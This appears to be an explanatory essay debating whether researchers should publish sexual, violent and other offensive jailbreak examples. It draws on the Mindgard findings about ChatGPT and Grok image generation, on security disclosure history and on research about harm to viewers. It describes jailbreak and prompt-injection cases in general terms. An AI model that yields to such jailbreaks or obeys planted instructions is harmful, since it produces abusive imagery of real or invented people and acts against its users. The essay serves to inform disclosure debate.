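# Publishing Sexual and Other Provocative Jailbreak Examples to Show AI Safety Weaknesses: The Ethical Debate

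## What a jailbreak demonstration contains and who sees it

Companies that offer AI models to the public prohibit certain kinds of output, such as pornographic pictures of real people and instructions for making weapons. Outsiders regularly find ways around these prohibitions, and some publish the output as proof. Much of it is sexual, gory, hateful or degrading, and security researchers, journalists, AI companies and ordinary readers disagree about whether it should be public. Some want the examples published because people tend to believe in a weakness once they can see its results. Others want them withheld to protect viewers, the people depicted, or anyone who might be harmed if a stranger copied the method. A third position is to publish only part of the evidence, such as a blurred picture or a count of failures.

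The AI models discussed here are programs that have learned from very large collections of text or images and produce new text or images on request. The request is called the prompt, and the result is called the output. A safeguard is any training, filter or rule meant to stop the model from producing prohibited material. Large products use several at once. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, an April 2026 safety document from OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, describes the company's safeguards for images. Classifiers, programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden, check the prompt before it goes to the image generator. A separate model then monitors the text and pictures going into the generator and the picture coming out.

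A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its developer has tried to prevent. The person doing it can use the same text box as any other customer, without breaking into the system, which is one reason outsiders can test these models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has spent two years testing leading models and working with their developers to fix weaknesses. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its staff found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system they tested, though experts now need longer to find one for some models. The UK government added in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that protection still varies between companies. Customers can't see these differences, and developers have an interest in describing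 their own products favorably.

Governments test models, and so do academics, journalists, hobbyists and companies that sell testing as a service. For these companies, a striking result is also an advertisement. In 2023, Yang, Hui and colleagues described *SneakyPrompt*, a program that automatically searched for prompts that would get past an image generator's filters. It obtained sexual images from OpenAI's DALL·E 2. DALL·E 2 is long obsolete, but by then researchers were already using sexual images to show that filters had failed.

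### The Mindgard case of June 2026

One of these companies is Mindgard, founded by Peter Garraghan, a professor of computing at Lancaster University. In early May 2026, its staff examined a prompt that ChatGPT users were sharing for the odd, comic pictures it produced. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reports that when the staff changed a word or two, they got images of sexual abuse, torture and maiming, none of which they had asked for. Jim Nightingale, the researcher who found the problem, wrote that the pictures left him in tears. Garraghan thought further probing would probably turn up worse, and Mindgard decided against it.

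Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May. The BBC later covered the findings, and the Nigerian business site Nairametrics summarised the BBC's account on 18 June in *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026). According to that summary, OpenAI first sent an automated reply, and an early attempt to block the prompt was easy to get round. After the BBC contacted it, OpenAI took further action and told the broadcaster that it had added safeguards against this type of prompt, but slightly reworded prompts still worked. Mindgard found the same behaviour when it tested again for its July post, and suspected that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's underlying tendency.

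In June, Mindgard was more open about its jailbreak method than about the resulting images. *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), from the security-software company Malwarebytes, describes a Mindgard post that explained the technique and showed the images with the most offensive parts covered. Mindgard also appears to have published at least some of its prompts, because readers arguing about the post online compared the wording of the first prompt with that of later ones. Several readers dismissed the post as marketing, and two reported that they could not reproduce the result.

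Malwarebytes declined to link to Mindgard's post, partly because the images might distress people even with the redactions, and partly because OpenAI had apparently not yet responded to Mindgard when the post went up. Its article did summarize the technique in one sentence, so its readers learned the idea behind the jailbreak without seeing the pictures. Nairametrics gave less detail, reporting that the prompt was a slightly altered version of a popular one and that the results were, in Garraghan's words, "very gruesome, sometimes sexualised, sometimes both together". Most of the ethical argument is about which of these versions should reach which audiences.

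### Four things to publish

A demonstration here means a published account meant to prove that a safeguard failed. It can include the prompt, the general method, the output, and statistics on how often the attack succeeds or how little it costs. A publisher can release any of these without the others.

The exact prompt is the best evidence for a sceptic with an account, who can paste it in and see the result. The evidence is imperfect because image generators return something different on each attempt and companies change their filters without notice, so the two readers who got nothing from Mindgard's prompt had not refuted Nightingale. But pasting takes no skill, so someone who wants to send such a picture to an ex-partner can use the prompt as easily as the sceptic can. Blocking the prompt did not end the danger, because near-copies kept working. Mindgard also found that the prompt and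 its variants worked on other image generators that OpenAI had no power to fix, including SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok.

A general method describes the kind of trick used without giving the exact wording. It persuades specialists, who can judge whether the trick is plausible and whether their own systems share the flaw, but to most other people it is just an assertion. It is less dangerous than a prompt on the day of publication, since readers must still work out the wording. But it may stay useful for longer, because developers can quickly block a specific prompt but have more trouble blocking every prompt that uses the same method. Omitting the prompt offers less protection when readers can easily work it out from the method, as they probably could with a jailbreak as simple as this one.

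The output persuades the widest audience, because nobody needs technical knowledge to be appalled by a picture. It also shows how bad the result is to people unwilling to run the prompt themselves. Without the prompt, though, a picture does not prove where it came from, and a single picture does not show how often the model would produce another like it. A gory image does not teach anyone how to make a second one, so the harm comes from seeing it or, where it shows a real person, from its existence and spread. Redaction reduces that harm but also removes some of the proof, since the covered part is usually the part in dispute.

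Statistics carry the least risk of exposing readers to harmful material. The most common is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that produce prohibited output. Other statistics measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. The testers found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for far less. Buyers and regulators can use such a ranking without reading any dangerous answers, but attackers can also use it to choose which model to try first.

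Success rates leave out what the material is like. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* reported that in tests on sexual content, the older ChatGPT Images 2.0 presented an unsafe image in 2.07 per cent of cases, against 0.52 and 1.04 per cent for two newer versions. The newer versions did better, at least on the prompts OpenAI chose, but the figures don't show whether the unsafe images were mild nudes or something much worse. When Mindgard ran the same jailbreak on two products, Grok's sexual images looked like studio work for a men's magazine, while ChatGPT's looked amateur, degrading and abusive. A success rate would count one of each as the same failure, so readers need a picture, or an honest description of one, to see the difference.

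An honest description is underrated. The captions in Mindgard's July post plainly state that one image shows a sexual assault and another a frightened woman tied up in a basement, and most adults will grasp the severity from the words. But a caption can't satisfy someone who suspects exaggeration. A trusted witness can partly address that doubt. When Mindgard reported that the jailbreak worked on Grok, the news site Axios examined the prompt before describing it as relatively simple in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Readers who trust Axios have a reason to believe the claim without running the prompt.

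### Four kinds of provocative content

At least four kinds of offensive example appear in jailbreak demonstrations. People often argue about them as if they were all alike, but a rule that suits one kind can make no sense for another.

Written erotica about fictional adults is the mildest kind of sexual jailbreak example. It depicts no real person, bookshops sell it, and in most countries adults may legally write, own and read it. A jailbreak that produces it mainly breaks the developer's rules. Publishing a passage may embarrass the company or put off some readers, but there is no obvious victim.

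Images of sexual violence or gore with no real subject are harder to look at, and readers can come across them without choosing to. The June pictures belong in this category, though Malwarebytes quoted Nightingale as writing that one dead woman "isn't real, but she is based on someone", or else on several murdered women. He inferred this from how generators learn from existing photographs, and did not trace the image to any particular person. If he was right, the line between invented and real victims is less clear than the category suggests. Still, nobody could recognise her, which matters when judging how publication affects living people.

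Sexual images of identifiable adults have a recognisable victim. When made or shared without the person's consent, they are usually called non-consensual intimate imagery, whether a camera or a model produced them. Earlier in 2026, Mindgard showed that ChatGPT could generate sexualised pictures of real people. Publishing such a picture as proof does some of the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent, and blurring the body does little to protect someone whose face or name is still shown.

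Sexual material depicting children is a separate case because possessing it is a crime in Britain and many other countries, even when it is AI-generated. A researcher therefore can't treat publishing such output as one option among several. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025 (*AI CSAM Report 2026*, 2026).

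### Rules borrowed from software security

Most people who publish jailbreaks take their ideas of good conduct from computer security, where people have debated for decades when to reveal a flaw. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a researcher who found a flaw in a program would typically tell the developer, or a clearing house such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and wait. Some developers did nothing for a long time. Starting in 1993, subscribers to the Bugtraq mailing list posted flaws in detail for everyone to read. Publishing all the details without waiting for the developer to consent or fix the flaw is called full disclosure. Its defenders argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already, that customers had a right to protect themselves, and that embarrassment was the best way to make developers act quickly. Its opponents replied that the posts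 also helped people who hadn't known about the flaws to exploit them.

The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a repair or an agreed delay. A deadline prevents publication from being put off indefinitely. In 2000 CERT announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after a report, whether or not a repair existed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, later made 90 days its standard.

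Mindgard broadly follows this pattern, with a shorter wait between reporting and publishing. It told OpenAI about the earlier flaw involving real people on 28 January and published 22 days later, on 19 February, according to the timeline in Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). It reported the Grok problem on 12 June and published on 14 July.

The security community's disclosure practices fit AI models only loosely, however. A repair to a software flaw usually either works or doesn't, but OpenAI blocked Mindgard's prompt while close variants still worked, so there was no clear date when the problem was fixed. A jailbreak can also affect several companies at once. Mindgard told SpaceXAI about Grok less than a week before the ChatGPT story appeared in the press, and anyone who had the prompt by then could have tried it on Grok too. The larger gap concerns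 the output. A report of a software flaw might include a crash log or a few lines of code, which nobody minds seeing, so the security community never had much need for a rule about displaying results. Its deadlines cover when to release a prompt or a method, but not whether to print a picture of a murdered woman at all.

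## The case for publishing the examples

The arguments for publishing jailbreak examples don't all support publishing the same thing. For example, someone can believe the public should know what a chatbot will produce but doubt that anyone needs the prompt. Most of the arguments come from computer security, where the cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the best-known version of them.

### The right to know

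Parents decide whether a child may use a chatbot, employers decide whether to buy one, and regulators decide whether its maker has broken the law. They can't decide well if only the maker knows how the chatbot behaves when someone tries to make it misbehave. Schneier likewise argues in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) that secrecy about software flaws stops people from judging their own risk, and that companies shouldn't be able to sell programs they know to be very insecure. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" and What They Mean for Transparent AI*, Hall, Mundahl and Park apply the security field's objections to secrecy to AI. They note that regulators, researchers and users are all asking for transparency, while AI companies are comparatively absent from these calls.

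Door locks are a good example. When the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to defeat master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building, locksmiths were furious. Yet Schneier pointed out in *Locks and Full Disclosure* (2003) that locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century, while customers hadn't heard of it.

AI companies' own reporting programmes can leave customers in the same position. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what happens when outsiders try to report jailbreaks privately. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which produced the leaderboard of attack costs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's covers even flaws that it has repaired. Anthropic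 recently opened a less restrictive channel for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes or have no programme. Researchers who want customers to hear about a flaw often have little choice but to publish independently, and many do so on X.

Still, a right to know what a product does doesn't obviously include a right to see the results. A parent who reads that a slightly altered comic prompt produced pictures of sexual abuse already knows the important fact. There needs to be a further reason to show the picture or print the prompt.

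### Evidence that a company can't wave away

Researchers usually publish examples because they may not be believed otherwise. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of software flaws "information anarchy". Bruce Schneier replied in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (2001), that a company can deny a flaw is real if the researcher describes it vaguely, and can call it theoretical if the researcher explains the science but supplies no working code. He accused Microsoft of doing both. He also described how Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the break as theoretical and maintained that the system was secure, so buyers had to decide whether to trust Intel or Ferguson.

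Readers can raise the same objections to descriptions and statistics about AI output. Some dismissed Mindgard's post about ChatGPT as marketing even though it included partly covered pictures, and they would probably have dismissed a written description too. A success rate depends on which outputs the tester counts as failures. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, questioned how researchers decide this and complained that they often don't consider whether the jailbreaks they find matter for safety. Readers who can see the output can judge whether it matters without relying on the tester's scoring rule.

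Full disclosure had serious opponents in the security field too. Spafford (2000), a computer scientist, answered its supporters' claims in a conference talk. He said it was no longer true that companies repair flaws only after public exposure, and that in any case nobody needed to publish an exploit, a working attack on the flaw, to get a repair. OpenAI's conduct in June 2026 partly supports him. The company did more after the BBC contacted it than after Mindgard's private report, so outside pressure seems to have helped, but the BBC had not yet shown its audience anything.

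### Evidence that other researchers can use

Schneier argued that researchers who can't read each other's findings will repeat each other's mistakes. The problem is worse in AI because models can be misused in so many ways. Sven Cattell, founder of the AI Village at the hacker conference DEF CON, wrote that a small team at a company, university or government body will always miss some use of a model, according to Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025). On this view, a strange sexual result found by a hobbyist is useful data because the company's testers may never have thought to ask for it.

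Many academic papers on jailbreaks now include a short defence of their own publication. *Moral Combat* (2026) accepts that malicious users may copy its attack, but calls publication essential because transparency alerts researchers to the problem and pushes developers to build better safeguards. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) comes with a database of attack features and prompt templates so that others can audit and reproduce the results. OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic were told about the findings in January 2026, before the paper was submitted.

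Sometimes the text of a jailbreak is the subject of the research. *Blind Compliance* (2026) analyses the language of a well-known jailbreak by comparing it with coercive control, a pattern of domination in abusive relationships. The paper concludes that it couldn't make this argument without reproducing the jailbreak, much as a critic can't analyse a poem without quoting it. It adds that the text was already circulating among jailbreakers, while security researchers had paid it little attention.

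Publishing the output is harder to justify on these grounds. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), from the security company Dreadnode, prints eight successful attacks on Meta's model Llama 4 Scout, with the prompts and the model's answers word for word. The subjects include stalking, suicide and chemical weapons, and the stated purpose is scientific reproducibility. But another laboratory needs only the prompt and the model to repeat the experiment. All eight attacks received the highest possible score, meaning a complete failure of safety, and the printed answers let readers judge whether they deserved it. That is useful, though a second laboratory or a few reviewers could do the same check in private. The examples also don't show how the model usually behaves, because the company chose them for maximum impact.

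Publishing a prompt also lets outsiders test a company's claim to have fixed the flaw. Schneier thought demonstration code was the only way to verify a software fix. When OpenAI told the BBC that it had added safeguards, anyone with Mindgard's prompt could try it, and could reword it to see how much the safeguards covered. Without the prompt, outsiders would have had to rely on what OpenAI and Mindgard said.

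### Whether secrecy protects anyone

These arguments would be weaker if keeping the examples secret kept people safe. Much of the debate about whether it does concerns prompt injection, which is closely related to jailbreaking. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them against its user's interests. Willison's *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* summarises research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which found that models can't reliably distinguish their own privileged text from text supplied by a stranger. The same confusion makes some jailbreaks possible, so the two problems overlap.

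*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an April 2025 essay on the security site mbgsec, argues against the software-style custom of reporting each successful prompt privately. It says that blocking one prompt protects almost nobody because another will turn up, often on the same day, and that announcing a fix makes things worse by giving users false confidence. An attacker who takes control of an agent can use it to do anything it could do for its user, so the risk comes from how much power the company chose to give it. The essay argues that organisations can't make an informed choice between that power and the risk without "visceral examples" of what could go wrong.

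The essay proposes treating successful prompts like malware. Security firms share information about each new virus quickly so that everyone can defend against it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Private disclosure is still useful when the company has made a mistake in the agent's design, because the company can correct it.

Disesdi Cox, who writes a newsletter on AI security, agreed that nobody can repair these weaknesses but drew the opposite conclusion. In *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem* (November 2025), she argued that publishing successful prompts makes everyone less safe. (OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping useful information from an opponent.) Even if a defender blocks 50,000 prompts, a nearly infinite number of variants remain unblocked, while an attacker can start from one published prompt and vary it until something works. She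 therefore thought that companies that post libraries of their test prompts endanger their own clients, and that they do it for attention.

Miessler (2025), who works in security testing himself, answered her in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* on the day her essay appeared. He first put her case in what he took to be its best form. Security researchers already agree that nobody should rush to publish a zero-day, a flaw the developer has no fix ready for, and a successful prompt that never gets a complete fix looks like a permanent zero-day. Miessler found this nearly convincing, but he thought a better comparison was Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made attacks that defenders use to test their own networks. Critics of Metasploit once made the same complaint that it would help criminals.

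Miessler gave two main reasons for publishing. The first is that defenders benefit from knowing how attacks work even if they can't stop them all, since preventing 50 to 90 per cent still greatly reduces risk. The second is that serious attackers don't need the help, because they have long known how to build programs that automatically combine and vary attack strings. He wrote that by late 2025 he could get an AI model to build such a program from a single request.

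Miessler is more convincing about serious attackers than about everyone else. His argument concerned companies defending their systems against professional attackers. Someone who wants a degrading picture of a classmate may have no idea where to start until a working prompt appears in a news feed. How often that happens is a factual question, and Miessler offered little evidence on whether openness does more good than harm overall. He had his AI system set more than 64 agents to argue the two sides, and reported mixed results that favoured openness. This debate among language models produced no new data about attacks.

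The shared premise is also open to doubt. The security company Adversa AI's *Top GenAI security resources* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both suggested that prompt injection may be inherent in language models. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods let them block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. If that is right, sending examples to developers privately is more useful than the mbgsec essay allows, and the case for waiting to publish is stronger.

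Researchers disagree about whether to publish jailbreaks that are already widely known. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with a repository of jailbreak prompts, and argues that releasing them adds nothing new because the code for most attacks is already public. Developers can also train their models on the collection to make them more resistant. *ADVERSA* (2026) used well-documented types of jailbreak against models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but withheld the exact wording, arguing that it might help attackers without adding much to the research. Both positions are reasonable. Printing another version of a well-known jailbreak probably does little harm but also tells the public little, so the case for printing it depends on whether someone needs it as proof or for replication.

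### How far the comparison with software goes

In 2001, Schneier defended full disclosure by asking readers to imagine a graph of the danger from a flaw over time. Danger rises when somebody discovers the flaw and again as word spreads. It jumps when somebody writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit the flaw, and it falls, though never to zero, once the company issues a repair. Schneier called the area under this curve the window of exposure. Publication increases the danger at first, but if it brings the repair forward by months or years, the total area shrinks.

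Parts of this apply to AI models without much change. Schneier explained in a 2007 essay why software companies neglected secret flaws. The damage fell mainly on users, so the company had little reason to spend money on fixes until there was bad publicity. Image generators are an even clearer case, because the woman in a fake nude may never have been the company's customer. Attackers can also find a jailbreak before any researcher does. ChatGPT users were already sharing a comic prompt that differed by a word or two from the one that shocked Mindgard.

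The comparison fails when there is no lasting repair, because the curve never falls much and publication may only raise it. For a similar reason, Schneier opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, that nobody can easily fix and whose exploitation would cause serious harm. An obscene picture of an invented person falls far short of that standard, but a reliable method for undressing real people in images comes closer, and under his own rule he might have withheld it.

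A software exploit is inoffensive to look at, and it is both the means of attack and the proof that the attack works, so arguing for publication of the proof meant arguing for publication of the code. In a jailbreak, the prompt is the equivalent of the exploit, and the output is more like the data an intruder steals. Schneier's argument doesn't require researchers to publish that output, just as it doesn't require a researcher who breaks into a hospital's computers to publish the patients' files.

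In *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* (2008), Schneier was wary of vendors who want secrecy, and compared them to the families of kidnap victims, who always have a good reason for making an exception in their own case. Locksmiths, a transit authority and a maker of election machines had all asked for exceptions. People who object to sexual jailbreak examples are asking for less, because a researcher who leaves out the picture can still name the company, describe the flaw and even publish the prompt.

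### The open jailbreakers

The best-known person to publish jailbreaks openly is an anonymous figure called Pliny the Liberator, who often announces one within hours or days of a new model's release. Pliny started sharing techniques publicly after several companies ignored private warnings, according to a *Time* article cited in Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). He says he wants people to understand the risks before malicious users exploit them.

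Pliny gave more reasons in VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024). He called disclosing jailbreak techniques a public service that does part of the companies' work, and said that attacking models is the best way to find flaws and get them fixed. He wanted people to know what AI can really do. He also said that content filters are mostly futile, that jailbreaks let models produce good things such as humour, songs and medical analysis, and that companies would probably do better to remove the restrictions. When the interviewer raised the sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift, Pliny defended red-teaming if done responsibly, and asked whether the user, the developer or the model is to blame for such pictures.

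These reasons conflict. Helping companies repair their safeguards makes sense only if the safeguards are worth having, but Pliny said that they mostly aren't, and that no company had ever fully fixed one of his jailbreaks. Someone who wants the restrictions gone has a reason to publish whether or not it makes anybody safer, but that is a position about freedom of information and needs a separate defence.

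By December 2025 Pliny and a colleague, John V, were helping to lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers that refuses projects whose data it can't release. Pliny sat out a $30,000 Anthropic challenge after demanding open data, according to *Jailbreaking AGI*, Latent Space's notes to a podcast interview with the two men. The pair regard safeguards as theatre because models that anyone can download are close behind the commercial ones. A determined person can use one of those models instead, but many people who might make a cruel picture on impulse will use the chatbot already on their phone, where a safeguard can still stop some of them.

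Pliny has had financial support from the investor Marc Andreessen and has done paid red-teaming, so publicity helps him, as it does Mindgard. Schneier complained about researchers who publish flaws to sell something, but added that a selfish motive doesn't make the information bad.

### No more than the proof needs

Outside Pliny's circle, most defenders of publication don't support releasing everything. In the February 2000 *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier called distributing exploits irresponsible and possibly criminal. By November 2001 he applied this only to easy-to-use exploits and said demonstration code benefits research. Both times he wanted researchers to warn the company a few weeks before publishing.

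Security firms still withhold some details. In November 2026, news of a flaw in Java, which runs on many servers, leaked before the planned date. The research firm Calif published its analysis after the fixes came out but withheld the attacks it had built for specific applications, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Miessler says that he and his friends in the business may share a technique but never the exact strings that worked against a client. The mbgsec essay, which makes the malware comparison, concedes that what firms share is really a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a file without containing it.

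Some AI researchers would publish their attack methods but withhold the harmful outputs. *The Trojan Example* (2025) argues that secrecy favours attackers, who probably use similar tricks already. But the researchers gave the full harmful outputs only to peer reviewers, planned a public release that included the attack templates without the harmful material, and excluded non-consensual sexual content from their tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are stricter, would keep both the full prompts and the harmful outputs confidential. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed.

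How much a researcher must publish depends on the claim. Mindgard needed one convincing example, and a prompt that a sceptic or a trusted witness could try, to show that ChatGPT could turn a comic prompt into an image of sexual violence. It would have needed a count to show how often this happened. Publishing twenty pictures would have distressed more people without settling either question.

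## The case against circulating the content

People who object to publishing jailbreak examples usually accept that the public should hear when a safeguard fails, but they oppose spreading the material itself. They argue that the material does harm or wrong whatever the publisher's purpose, that anyone who republishes it shares the responsibility, and that the publisher could have made the same point without it. If all three premises hold, there is little reason left to publish the material. The argument applies even if no reader copies the method and the material shows no real person, though either would raise further objections.

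### Offence and harm

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1988), distinguished harming people from offending them. As Simpson (2018) explains in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, Feinberg counted something as a harm only if it wrongfully set back a person's interests. Offence covers unpleasant states of mind that fall short of this, including disgust, shock, embarrassment and affront to someone's values. Unlike harm, which a person can suffer without noticing, offence exists only if somebody feels it.

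Feinberg thought preventing serious offence was always a good reason for a criminal ban, provided the ban would probably work and nothing else would work as well with no greater drawbacks. He asked readers to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while other passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. The sight does the onlookers no lasting damage, but they can't think about anything else and can't easily leave. Feinberg compared the experience to a foul smell or a piercing noise, which the law already treats as a nuisance.

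He accepted that a stronger reason can outweigh a good one. Offence counts for more when it is intense and many people feel it, and for less when they could easily have avoided it. Lawmakers should also consider whether the offender meant to upset anyone and whether the act served a worthwhile purpose. A publisher can hold itself to a higher standard than the criminal law sets, but the same considerations apply.

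For jailbreak examples, the answers depend on both what a picture shows and where it appears. Mindgard's images of torture and sexual abuse are seriously offensive by any standard. But someone who opens a security company's article about violent AI images knows roughly what to expect and can close the page. Someone who comes across the same image while scrolling through X had no such choice, and is closer to the passenger on the bus. Publishing a picture is valuable when it settles whether a disputed failure happened, but a tenth picture of the same failure adds very little.

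Feinberg's condition that nothing milder would work also counts against withholding every picture. If a warning and a click would spare nearly everyone who doesn't want to look, their offence is no reason to hide the picture from everyone else. A click doesn't help with what Feinberg called profound offences, which outrage even people who don't witness them. Abuse of a corpse is the usual example, and Feinberg thought comparing such cases to nuisances couldn't explain them. Some people may feel the same outrage at strangers sharing a picture of a murdered woman, though it is harder to say on whose behalf they feel it if she never existed.

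Simpson accepts that offence can limit people's freedom but doubts that regulating it helps. He separates the immediate aversion almost anyone feels at, say, a gory photograph from the longer brooding that may follow, which depends on what the viewer thinks the episode meant. A woman who glimpses a stranger's genitals because his clothes slipped on a sports field will probably forget it sooner than one targeted by a flasher. He conjectures that official rules against offence teach people to brood, and so produce more offence. Even if he is wrong about the law, his distinction applies to security reports. A report can explain why it includes a horrible picture, which may shorten the brooding but won't reduce the immediate aversion.

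### Evidence from people who see the material at work

The objection is much stronger if looking at this material makes people ill, because everyone counts illness as a harm. Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, who decide whether a platform should remove flagged material.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and about two-thirds dealt with child abuse. They reported an average of 13 unwanted memories of their work in the previous fortnight. On standard questionnaires, 26 per cent scored high enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, and almost half scored high enough to suggest depression.

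The same team also compared 19 American moderators with 26 people who labelled data or did technical support, this time adding clinical interviews. Five moderators passed the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one of them. The moderators' PTSD symptom scores averaged about 5 out of 80, compared with almost zero in the other group. Moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but in groups this small, a few people can change that ratio a lot.

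Neither comparison shows that the material caused the illness, because nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job. In the international survey, stress outside work, negative habits of thought and a tendency to cope by avoidance predicted symptoms of PTSD or depression, but hours of daily exposure didn't reliably do so. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that working conditions and how moderators respond matter, in addition to how much they see. However, two earlier surveys they review found more distress among moderators with more exposure.

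Red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, have had less attention than moderators. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that there was little empirical research on how the work affects them. Moderators look at what other people have made, but *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red-teamers role-play with the model and help to create the material that upsets them.

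*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested models, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed did any red-teaming. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, though people who saw more harmful material each week slept worse. Some interviewees described moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own values. One tester had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers talk. The better people were at getting harmful output from a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another tester found it reassuring to run a prepared list of prompts, because somebody else had thought of them.

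*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, a group many Koreans look down on. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots such as ChatGPT to repeat the stereotypes about them, and judged that they had succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts. Between the start and end of the session, their distress rose by about one standard deviation, a large effect, and their negative emotions also increased. They became more conscious of stigma and thought that other people valued their group less, but their self-esteem didn't measurably change. The researchers were worried enough by five participants' reactions to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted a longer session, and many felt that they were protecting others like themselves.

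The study had no comparison group and used insulting text rather than sexual or violent pictures, but it suggests that less than an hour of fairly mild material can upset people when it is about them. How long the distress lasts is less clear. The researchers offered help to anyone with lasting distress, and nobody reported any.

These studies support protecting testers more than they support withholding results from readers. Testers see the output whether or not anyone publishes it. Jim Nightingale had already cried over Mindgard's pictures before the company decided which ones to show. Readers of a jailbreak report see a handful of images, had no part in making them and can stop at any time. None of these researchers studied such readers. The diagnostic manual that Gauthier and colleagues used accepts repeated or extreme exposure to other people's traumas as a possible cause of PTSD, but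 excludes exposure through pictures or film unless it is part of someone's work. This diagnostic rule doesn't prove that no reader suffers, but one picture seems much more likely to cause passing distress than illness.

A few readers, especially survivors of sexual violence, may react far more strongly. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants whose screening answers suggested that the session might retraumatise them, but a website can't screen its readers this way.

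### Whether a picture can subordinate women

Publishing this content might wrong people even if it upsets no one who sees it. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon claimed that pornography is itself an act of subordinating women, as well as a cause of their subordination. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on *Langton's "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts"* trace her wording to an Indianapolis ordinance that she helped draft and the courts later struck down. The ordinance defined pornography as "the graphic sexually explicit subordination of women in pictures or words", so the claim doesn't cover sexual material that subordinates no one. Erotica about two adults who treat each other as equals would probably be exempt, but it would be hard to exempt Mindgard's pictures of terrified and mutilated women.

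The philosopher Rae Langton defended MacKinnon's claim in *Speech acts and unspeakable acts* (1993), using J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts. Many readers had thought the claim confused, since a picture can't obviously do anything to anyone. Austin observed that people often do things by speaking. A judge who says "I sentence you to ten years" imposes the sentence by saying so. Philosophers call what a speaker does in saying something an illocutionary act, and distinguish it from the effects that follow, such as the prisoner's despair. Langton argued that pornography can perform illocutionary acts too. In her view, it can rank women as inferior, and it can silence them by helping to create conditions in which a woman's refusal no longer counts as a refusal.

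If she is right, printing a pornographic jailbreak example could repeat the act, and the publisher's good intentions might not cancel it. Jennifer Saul replied in *Pornography, speech acts and context* (2006) that a picture or film performs no speech act on its own. She imagined a woman called Ethel who writes "I do" on a sign and uses it to get married, to promise to return her library books and to confess to a murder. What Ethel does with the sign depends on the occasion. Saul thought pornography worked the same way, so at most some viewings of it subordinate women. Feminists who watch a film to criticise it are not taking part in subordination, and a security researcher documenting a failed filter seems to be in the same position.

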